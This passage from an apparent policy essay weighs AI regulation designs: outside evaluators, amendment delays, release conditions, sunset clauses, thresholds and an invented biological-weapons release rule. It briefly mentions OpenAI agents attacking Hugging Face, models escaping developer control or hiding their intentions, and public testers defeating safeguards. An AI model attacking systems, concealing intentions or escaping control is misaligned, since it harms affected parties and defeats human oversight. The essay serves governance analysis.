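OpenAI's program falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

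The details of Apollo's agreement matter more than the number of evaluators. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would at least let readers know that something was missing.

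Gyges argues that even METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also considers it understaffed, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Anthropic announced METR's terms of access a month after he wrote this, but it can still revoke METR's authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

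Giving outside evaluators access to a company's evidence can make that evidence harder to explain away, even if the evaluators have no authority to act on it. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's claims about how far AI had automated its research. Those claims relied substantially on private tests and a staff survey, so no one could have checked them properly from the public report alone. An evaluator who finds that a company has misread its own results can tell the public but cannot stop the model. A law would have to give the evaluator or a regulator that power. Even Illinois' mandatory audits, which start in 2028, provide only for inspection and publication.

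### Rules that are harder to weaken than to tighten

A company that doesn't want to act on the evidence can also rewrite the trigger. A rule on amendments can slow this down without preventing improvements. For example, a company that wanted to raise its threshold for automated AI research would have to publish the new text and its reasons, invite comments, and wait six months with the old threshold still in force. It could lower the threshold the same day.

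A six-month delay would have kept Anthropic's pause promise in force until late August 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic might have found it harder to argue that the public case for strict measures was weak. Employees, customers and legislators would also have had time to object.

Existing rules provide only part of this. Anthropic publishes its revisions with explanations, and OpenAI has set conditions for relaxing its requirements, but neither has to wait months before a change takes effect. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can weaken a trigger before explaining why.

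A company might respond to an amendment rule by choosing vague or undemanding triggers from the start. It could also leave the text alone and interpret it more generously, which a delay on amendments wouldn't prevent unless someone else judged the evidence. A delay would also keep mistaken triggers in force for longer, and Anthropic's original trigger for self-copying models may have been one of these.

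The rule is also hard to combine with the flexible definitions that Winter and Bullock favor. They want agencies to update definitions quickly so that the law keeps up with AI. But an agency that can quickly extend a rule to new models can exempt them just as quickly, unless the law sets a slower procedure for exemptions.

### What a company can do alone

Karnofsky would object to making company promises more binding, because that would put pressure on the staff who interpret the tests. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and such goals suit preparation well. A company can set a date for building a better filter or testing a new security system, and the work will be useful even if it finishes late.

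Goals are much less suited to deciding when to stop. Anthropic says that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, but according to Williams and Freund, it also makes clear that the goals aren't hard commitments. A company with a rival close behind may readily accept some embarrassment to avoid a pause. Karnofsky's objection is strongest when the company judges itself. If an outside evaluator with no stake in the answer decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, pressure on the company's staff would matter less. Combining a binding promise with an outside evaluator therefore works better than using either alone.

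A company can adopt much of this without waiting for a law. It can act on uncertainty, set early thresholds, test safeguards in advance, invite evaluators in and promise notice before it weakens its policy. It could even set a date for adding filters. But it can reverse all of these decisions, and they don't restrain its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

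Only a law can create an evaluator whom companies can't dismiss, a starting date that applies to all of them, or an official power to halt a model. During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer argued that nobody yet knew enough to write particular triggers into law. It suggested a middle course in which governments would make companies keep their own commitments without dictating them. This would make the promises more credible, but a company could avoid trouble by promising very little, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

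Companies may need legal help even to cooperate voluntarily. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Winter and Bullock suggest official guidance or legal protection for companies that share certain kinds of safety information. An agreement to delay new models would go well beyond sharing information and probably need its own exemption.

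## Design features that answer the ratchet critic

Designers tend to think more about how an AI restriction starts than about how it ends. Officials then have to decide how to end it, when they may face blame for lifting it and lobbying from people who want to keep it. A rule that sets out in advance the terms for ending the restriction leaves officials less to decide.

### A release condition written with the trigger

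If a rule states from the start what evidence will end a restriction, an official only has to check whether the developer has supplied that evidence, not make a new decision to lift the restriction. The evidence has to be about the safeguards around the model or the risk that remains, because the model's capability won't fall.

In broad terms, when the FDA puts a drug trial on clinical hold, it must explain in writing what is wrong. Once the company submits a complete answer, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold or give its reasons for keeping it. The company knows what to fix, and officials can't prolong the hold just by ignoring the answer.

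Anthropic (2026) proposes something similar for AI in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for governments. An agency could stop a developer from deploying more of its most capable models until the developer corrected certain violations, such as having models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards on. The developer could therefore end such a ban by improving the safeguards, without making the models less capable. The framework also suggests that emergency restrictions could end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

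In November, Amodei proposed a rule with the same logic. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that the government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A law would still have to specify how much improvement is enough, but the rule would give developers more guidance than the June order against Claude Fable 5, which had no public release condition.

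If a restriction is lifted on the condition that safeguards work, that condition can stop being met within a month. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness for its biological-weapons protections, because future attackers will adapt. Officials who lift a restriction because a filter stops today's attacks will want the power to bring it back, so a developer could never be sure the restriction was gone for good.

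### A standard of proof that some method can meet

Barnett fears that a temporary pause would never end, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe. The obvious remedy is to ask for evidence of a kind that existing methods can produce.

Suppose a rule lets a developer remove its biology filters if a trial shows that novices using the unfiltered model have little chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks. If each novice's true chance of success is p, the probability that all n participants fail is (1 − p)^n. The trial can rule out a given p with 95 percent confidence only if n is large enough to bring that probability below 5 percent and every participant fails.

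| Chance of success to rule out | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

A large developer could pay for 29 participants and probably for 299. The strictest standard would keep the filters in place forever, even if the model were harmless, because nobody is going to train and supervise 30,000 people in a laboratory. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks. The true rate could be as high as about 11.5 percent, so the result would have narrowly missed even the 10 percent standard.

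Security rules can have the same flaw. According to the RAND report that Anthropic cites, nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers. A law that required such protection before training would therefore amount to a ban, even if lawmakers did not intend one.

Karnofsky thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades to develop. If so, a regulator that demanded risk assessments like those nuclear plants carry out might hold AI back for that long. The regulator could instead accept the best method available now and ask for a better one when it exists, which is how Karnofsky wants companies to treat their commitments. A ratchet critic would worry that the standard might rise each time a developer was about to meet it, so the rule should let developers finish under the standard in force when they applied.

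The weakness of this feature is that the best available method may not be good enough. A trial with novices gives useful information about misuse, but no existing test can reliably show that a very capable model isn't hiding its intentions, and a deferral critic would call this a reason not to build the model. An achievable standard is therefore much easier to defend for restrictions on misuse than for those meant to prevent loss of control.

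### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, so inaction removes the rule. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that such clauses suit newly recognized risks especially well. Legislators often respond to a new danger before they know much about it, and a deadline makes them reconsider once they know more. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding on similar grounds, as he expected each vote to make Congress deliberate again and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

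The American record is mixed.

| Temporary law | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bankruptcy law, 1800 | 5 years | Congress repealed it after 3 years |
| Independent counsel law, 1978 | 5 years | Congress renewed it several times, then let it lapse in 1999 |
| Assault weapons ban, 1994 | 10 years | Congress let it lapse in 2004 |
| Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | About 4 years | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006; the rest lapsed in 2020 |
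| Federal support for terrorism insurance, 2002 | 3 years | Congress has extended it repeatedly |

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new expiration dates for the other two, which covered business-records orders and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and later extended them several times.

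In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used the records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, opponents used the deadline to end that practice. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020 because politicians couldn't agree on terms for renewing them.

A ratchet critic can point to the 14 provisions that became permanent at the first review. Defenders of sunsets can reply that the later deadlines gave critics of the provisions a power they would otherwise have lacked. But no provision lapsed because someone had shown that terrorism was no longer a threat. The insurance law is a clearer failure. Gersen writes that the market had already recovered significantly when Congress passed it, so it may never have been necessary, yet Congress has kept extending it.

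We can't infer from five well-known laws how often temporary laws lapse. Gersen observes that legislators frequently extend temporary laws and sometimes repeal permanent ones, so a law's official duration is a poor predictor of how long it will last. Kysar (2011) is more critical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers the better information or flexibility that supporters promise, and that they harm the political process.

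About half the American states adopted sunset laws after 1976, mainly to remove unneeded agencies and rules. Reviews typically take place every four to twelve years (Mercatus Center, 2015). Legislative staff or state auditors recommend ending, changing or keeping a law or board. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes a 2025 statistical study he wrote with T. Jones. They found the most consistent gains where states applied sunsets to whole agencies, though the size of the gains varied considerably between states. Sunsets worked best when the threat of expiry was credible and legislators had to actively choose renewal. Otherwise, the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

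Vague criteria can make a deadline symbolic. Suppose a law requiring biology filters comes up for renewal, and reviewers have to decide whether it "remains necessary". If there has been no attack, the agency can say that the filters work, while companies can say that they were never needed. No evidence can settle the dispute, so legislators will probably renew the law to be safe.

The reviewers could do much better if the law required them to find out whether novices with an unfiltered model outperform novices without one, and how many legitimate questions the filters block. They could collect this evidence before the deadline, and legislators who ignored it would have to explain why.

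Even critics of regulation can be vague about when it should end. Ball has proposed that private bodies with government licenses oversee AI developers. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, an online review of the idea, he regards this as transitional, to be reconsidered after "some measure of stability has been found". Reasonable people could disagree for years about whether that had happened.

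Designers should also think about what will replace a rule when it expires. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* finds that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply without it acceptable. If the end of a halt on training would leave no AI rules, even legislators who dislike the halt may vote to extend it. They could more easily let it expire if the law then required only testing and reporting.

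*After the sunset* argues that temporary laws continue to influence behavior after they expire, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. For example, a company that has already built a good filter may keep using it to protect its reputation. These lasting effects make expiry less dangerous, but some of the law's burdens may also continue.

A sunset clause is a poor substitute for a release condition, mainly because its date has no connection to the danger. A five-year rule on AI might end just as models became capable enough to justify it. It might also restrict a model for four years after evidence showed it was harmless.

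### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Because a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, a rule can expand without anyone deciding to expand it. Lawmakers can prevent this by raising the threshold over time or by defining it relative to the best current models.

The EU AI Act does some of both. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A state department recommends changes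 to the law's definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

Officials who have the power to raise a threshold may not use it. The Commission has left the European threshold unchanged since the act became law in 2024. An official who raises a threshold takes some of the same personal risk as one who lifts a ban, because a newly exempt model might later cause harm.

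A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the computation used for the largest model, avoids this problem because it moves without an official decision. But it can exempt a model that is still dangerous. At the recent rate of growth in training computation, a model that was the world's largest at release would fall below the threshold about a year and a half later.

Designers can reduce this danger by moving the threshold only for duties that concern the most advanced AI, such as reporting new and poorly understood capabilities. A safeguard against a known danger would apply to each model until its developer met the release condition.

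### Rules for large developers instead of models

Regulating companies is another way to stop a rule from spreading. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their illustrative law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

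Their argument begins with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it used more computation to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding although it almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. Training computation is also getting harder to define. Regulators would have to decide, for instance, whether to count the computation used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed training run, and each answer gives companies a new way to stay just under the threshold.

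A trigger based directly on dangerous behavior would create a different problem, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for the behavior. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main purposes of regulation at this stage is to find out how dangerous AI is, so it makes little sense for the rules to apply only after someone has found out.

They add that some risks don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law that covers the company can address these failures. It also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model, since it can require the company to report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying.

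For a ratchet critic, the main attraction is that companies change more slowly than models. A university or start-up won't come under the law just because chips have become cheaper. But if AI budgets keep growing quickly, a $1 billion spending threshold will eventually cover companies far from the frontier, so legislators would still have to raise it from time to time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split itself into several companies that each spend less than the limit. They reply that courts already deal with this trick in banking and labor law, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to cheap models made by small developers. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They think special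 rules for the largest developers would still be necessary.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) helps explain why this objection is serious. In recent years, developers have made models more capable mainly by training them with more computation. This concentrated advanced AI in a few companies and made it easier for regulators to follow. If progress comes to depend less on scale, a list of the largest spenders will be a worse guide to where the danger is.

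Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The criteria would exempt most small companies, even if their models were dangerous.

None of this determines how heavy the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with anything from disclosure requirements to constant inspections like those at nuclear plants. An unnecessary permanent licensing system could do a great deal of harm even if it covered only five companies.

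### Graded actions

A restriction that becomes permanent does less damage if it is mild. Designers can therefore start with mild requirements, such as reports or a particular safeguard, and allow a halt only after these have failed.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a plan for a "regulatory ladder" of this kind. Its original roadmap describes the ladder as "requirements that scale with risk". Current models would need transparency and basic oversight. More capable ones would need stricter outside testing, stronger incident reporting and closer government supervision. The most advanced might need regulation like that of nuclear energy or finance.

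On July 8, a week after its deadline, Anthropic said the *Advanced AI Framework* fulfilled this goal. The framework would require developers to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days and regularly engage an independent evaluator. An agency could respond to violations with fines, then with a ban on deploying further models, and in extreme cases with limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, legislators could require the agency to go to court, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

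This is less graduated than Anthropic promised, because the penalties become more severe but the duties on developers do not increase at stated levels of capability. Anthropic suggests only that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models improve. A future legislature would have to decide whether to tighten the rules, and Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would justify loosening them again.

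InfoCom reports that Amodei has since proposed an intermediate step, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. Such a delay gives evaluators some time to find problems, and a ratchet critic should prefer it to a pause with no end date.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, sets a very high bar for the final step, blocking a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal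 judge. Needless halts would be rare under such a law, but Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

Ratchet critics may also doubt that governments will stop at the mild steps. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and by June 2026 it was asking for the government to have the power to block models. Amodei wanted the change because, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports, he thought Claude Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity around the world and shown that leading models posed real risks. That is a better reason to expand regulation than an agency looking for more to do. But if better defenses later removed those risks, the blocking power would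 remain, because Anthropic's framework gives it no end date.

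## Where the two sets of features conflict, and one rule that combines them

Some of the features in the last two sections conflict, most clearly when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. A policy of acting on any risk that testers can't rule out keeps the model restricted, while a sunset clause lifts the restrictions unless someone makes the case for renewing them.

### Catching more dangers means restricting more harmless models

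Early thresholds and cautious triggers lower the late rate but also produce more restrictions in easy worlds. Suppose again that there is a 20 percent chance of a hard world. A quick test raises the alarm in 90 percent of hard worlds and 40 percent of easy ones. A slow laboratory trial does so in 60 percent of hard worlds and 5 percent of easy ones. (These numbers are invented.) A government that relied on the quick test would miss only 10 percent of hard worlds, but 64 percent of its restrictions would be needless. If it relied on the trial, it would miss 40 percent of hard worlds, but only 25 percent of its restrictions would be needless.

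A study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights shows how far two triggers can diverge. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had an AI model and others only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in several of these fields, but the study confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. A trigger based on the quality of the instructions would therefore have fired in more fields than one based on how much people's plans improved. The study covered only written plans, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried them out.

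Designers also have to choose a baseline for comparison. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reproduces, compares models with the tools available in 2021. With that fixed baseline, every capable model may count as dangerous from now on, even if it adds nothing to what people can already download. But if testers compared each model with the latest public ones, many small improvements could add up to a serious danger without any single model crossing the threshold.

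### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a restriction expires every year and legislators renew it with the same probability each time. If that probability is 0.9, the restriction has a 59 percent chance of surviving five renewals (0.9^5). If it is 0.5, the chance is about 3 percent. In an easy world the renewal probability needs to be 0.5, but in a hard world it needs to be at least 0.9, since even then the restriction has a 41 percent chance of lapsing while the danger remains.

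No single renewal probability can reliably keep a restriction in hard worlds and let it lapse in easy ones. If renewal is equally likely in both worlds, the chance of lapsing in a hard world and the chance of surviving in an easy one add up to 100 percent. At a probability of 0.75 per renewal, for example, the restriction would lapse in 76 percent of hard worlds and survive in 24 percent of easy ones. Expiry helps only if legislators are more likely to renew a restriction when the danger is real. For the same reason, Bostrom's model does better when the launch date depends on test results.

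The length of the term also favors one critic or the other. Five yearly reviews give legislators five chances to lift the restriction on a dangerous model by mistake. A single review after five years, with the same odds as each yearly review, would keep the restriction in 90 percent of hard worlds, but also in 50 percent of easy ones. This comparison assumes that the yearly reviews are independent, but reviewers who use the same flawed test every year will probably repeat its mistake.

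International agreements have rarely made their end depend on evidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole agreement. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability, because everyone can tell when it has passed, but low on accuracy, because the date is a poor guide to the risk. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can also spend its last months preparing to build larger models. Progress in safety research is a more accurate condition, but harder to verify.

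Finke recommends a five-year term for a treaty that limits training computation, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If countries can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the treaty for two years or end it. This gives experts time to write good conditions, but countries would have to accept the limits before knowing what would lift them.

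### Protecting a trigger also protects its mistakes

A six-month wait before a company can weaken a trigger also delays fixing mistakes, and laws take even longer to fix. According to Winter and Bullock, earlier versions of California's SB 1047 had a definition of covered models that was easier to update. They think legislators probably added the $100 million cost threshold to assure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses. A ratchet critic would welcome that assurance, but because of the threshold, the law would have missed DeepSeek's cheaper model.

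*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that open-ended standards may be better than rules that specify exactly what information triggers action, because AI systems can change abruptly. Such standards give officials the discretion to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. But developers can't tell what would make an official act, or what they would have to show to get the official to stop.

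| Feature | Effect in a hard world | Effect in an easy world |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier or more cautious trigger | Misses fewer dangers | Causes more needless restrictions |
| Automatic expiry | May end protection too soon | Ends needless restrictions |
| Slow procedure for weakening a rule | Protects the trigger from commercial pressure | Keeps mistakes in force |
| Preparation | Speeds up the response | Helps testers clear harmless models sooner |
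| Independent judge | Stops companies from explaining danger away | Stops officials from ignoring evidence of safety |
| Graded actions | Give some protection before there is proof | Make a false alarm less harmful |
| Published criteria for starting and stopping | Stop companies from always asking for more evidence | Stop officials from doing the same |

Cautious triggers, expiry and slow amendments mostly reduce error in one world by increasing it in the other. Preparation, independent judgment, graded actions and published criteria can reduce error in both, though they also have weaknesses.

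Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that regulators who are given new powers may look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected officials should oversee the regulators, and that most of their proposed measures only gather information or build expertise. Publishing criteria also encourages people to manipulate them. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet a release condition whatever its purpose, while people who want the restriction to continue may work just as hard to stop them from meeting it.

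Even preparation can cause delay. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. His example is California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its deadlines for writing rules. Such a clause prevents arbitrary enforcement, but a government that disliked the law could stop it from ever taking effect by not staffing the regulator.

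### An illustrative rule for biological weapons

The following rule is an invented example, and its numbers are there to make the choices concrete. It covers only limits on releasing a model that may help novices make biological weapons.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| First trigger | With its filters off, the model passes the quick biology tests, so testers can't rule out that it helps novices |
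| First action | The developer may offer the model only through its own service, with filters on a published list of biology tasks and exemptions for verified scientists |
| Second trigger | In a laboratory trial, novices do clearly better with the model than with the internet alone or with AI that anyone can already download |
| Second action | Only vetted organizations may use the model |
| Default when a trial is unclear | The filters stay, but the second action doesn't start |
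| Judge | A public panel with no financial ties to AI developers, which must publish its data and decide within 60 days of a trial |
| Expiry | Each restriction ends after 12 months unless the panel renews it using a new trial; an unclear result is enough to renew the filters but not the second action |
| If the panel holds no trial | The filters continue for one more year and the second action ends |
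| Release condition | A trial that rules out a doubling of novices' success ends both actions; safeguards that survive a public attack test end only the second |
| Limit on the whole rule | If no trial confirms a danger in any model for three years, the filter requirement ends unless the legislature renews it |
| Changes | The panel must give six months' notice before loosening the rule; it can tighten the rule immediately, but the change lapses after six months unless the panel confirms it following public comment; a court can approve the correction of a proven error within 30 days |

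The rule resolves the main conflict by treating mild and severe actions differently. The panel can require filters on the basis of uncertainty alone, but it needs direct evidence before it can ban public use of the whole model. If that ban expires because a new trial gives unclear results, the filters remain.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is the closest real example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay it by weeks or months to build more precise filters. In August, it narrowed the filters, and in its tests about 85 percent fewer biology questions went to a less capable model. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model, so scientists can't yet use it for professional drug development. A developer can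 therefore start with a broad restriction and relax it within two months, although here Anthropic both wrote the rules and judged the results.

The second trigger includes a comparison with freely available AI because restricting a model achieves little if people can download an equally helpful one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) similarly calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule" because two equally capable models may need different release policies if one has many substitutes. The filters use the fixed comparison with the internet alone, so a model can't escape them through a series of small improvements.

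The trial must be large enough to give a clear result, and the size needed depends on how often novices succeed unaided. Suppose 20 percent complete the laboratory tasks with the internet alone. A trial with 130 people in each group would then have about an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling if the model is harmless. It would have a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model that doubles novices' success rate. If only 5 percent succeed unaided, close to the rate in the trial by Hong and colleagues, each group would need about 620 people. The panel should therefore choose tasks that roughly one in five unaided novices can complete, although success on easier tasks is weaker evidence of the ability to make a real weapon.

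If trials decided every renewal, the filters would have a 20 percent chance of being renewed each year in this easy world and a 97.5 percent chance in this hard one. Their chance of surviving five renewals would be about 0.03 percent in the easy world and 88 percent in the hard one. No single renewal probability could separate the two worlds this well. These figures assume, however, that the laboratory tasks measure the real danger.

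The rule must also specify when a model needs a new test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes aviation standards that define which changes to a software tool require a new approval and place the burden of proof on the company applying for it. The panel could treat additions to an AI model the same way. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), software that lets a model plan and use other tools can increase its abilities. A developer that added such software would have to retest the model or show that the change didn't matter.

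### How the rule works in five cases

In an easy world with no alarm, the model fails the quick biology tests, the developer releases it without the filters, and the rule adds only the expense of testing. This case will be rare because leading models already pass most of these tests.

In **an easy world with a false alarm**, the model passes the quick tests but wouldn't help a novice in a laboratory. Filters apply from the first day, and students may get worse answers to harmless questions. If the panel runs one trial a year, the filters have a 20 percent chance of lasting beyond the first trial and a 4 percent chance of lasting beyond the second.

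The June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows the benefit of comparing a model with public ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it was correct, a similar rule for cyberattacks would have given officials no grounds for withdrawing the model. Some of the burden remained after they lifted the order, because Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests.

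The rule doesn't handle false alarms well when developers replace their models quickly. Each new model that passes the quick tests needs its own trial, so the panel might only ever clear old models while the newest ones still have filters. The three-year limit stops this from continuing forever without a vote.

**In a hard world with clear evidence**, the filters are already in place when the trial shows that the model helps novices, and the panel can restrict the model within 60 days without a new law. The developer must then build safeguards that survive a public attack test. Finke explains why this test must be open to everyone. In one experiment, testers attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours, and none defeated its protections on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days.

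The second action might therefore last for years, as it should if the model remains dangerous. But neither action would protect the public from a stolen model or one that a foreign company had released.

The rule is weakest in a hard world with ambiguous evidence. Suppose the model raises novices' success by half, from 20 to 30 percent. A trial with 130 people in each group would rule out a doubling, and so lift the restrictions on the model, about one time in four. It would often give no clear result, leaving the filters as the public's only protection.

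A trial with novices could also miss the people who pose the greatest danger, because a trained team might benefit from a model that is useless to a beginner. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give significant help to a malicious actor, and it mentions governments that probably maintain biological weapons programs. If three years passed without a confirmed danger, the filters that protect the public would end unless legislators voted to renew them, and the legislators would have no clear evidence to guide their vote.

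A judging panel influenced by the companies could prevent the second action from ever starting by not holding trials, but the filters would still last up to two years for each model. A panel influenced by people who want permanent restrictions could also avoid trials, but it could not use the delay to keep a model from the public or to keep the filters on it for more than two years.

Either kind of panel could do more damage by rigging a trial. If it chose tasks that almost nobody could complete, the results would always be unclear and the filters would keep being renewed. Publishing the data would let outsiders notice this, and a court could order new tasks. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends that independent researchers and civil society help govern the evaluations, partly so that leading companies can't define security as whatever preserves their advantage. The ratchet side has the same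 danger, since a company whose own model had been cleared might want the panel to keep restricting a rival's.

### What each critic could still object to

A deferral critic could object that the rule never stops a release on suspicion alone. A laboratory trial takes months, and during that time only filters protect the public, and attackers may defeat them. The rule also doesn't cover models that a company is still training or using internally, and it can't protect anyone until a legislature passes it. A critic who thinks a single biological attack could kill millions might reasonably want the second action to start when the quick tests fail to rule out a danger, and end only when a trial clears the model.

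A ratchet critic could answer that this would turn almost every leading model into a restricted one. Even the milder rule would be severe for developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't enforce filters on copies that others control. For them, the first action amounts to a ban on open release, and ambiguous evidence could trigger it. A legislature could exempt open models, but those are the models whose release nobody can undo.

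The ratchet critic could also argue that legislators might renew the filter requirement at every vote, whatever the trials found. Once the panel existed, they might ask it to judge chemical weapons or cyberattacks as well. That would sometimes be justified, but each extension would need its own trigger, comparison and release condition. The rule would be much harder to extend to models that might escape human control, because no existing test could reliably show that a model did not pose that risk.
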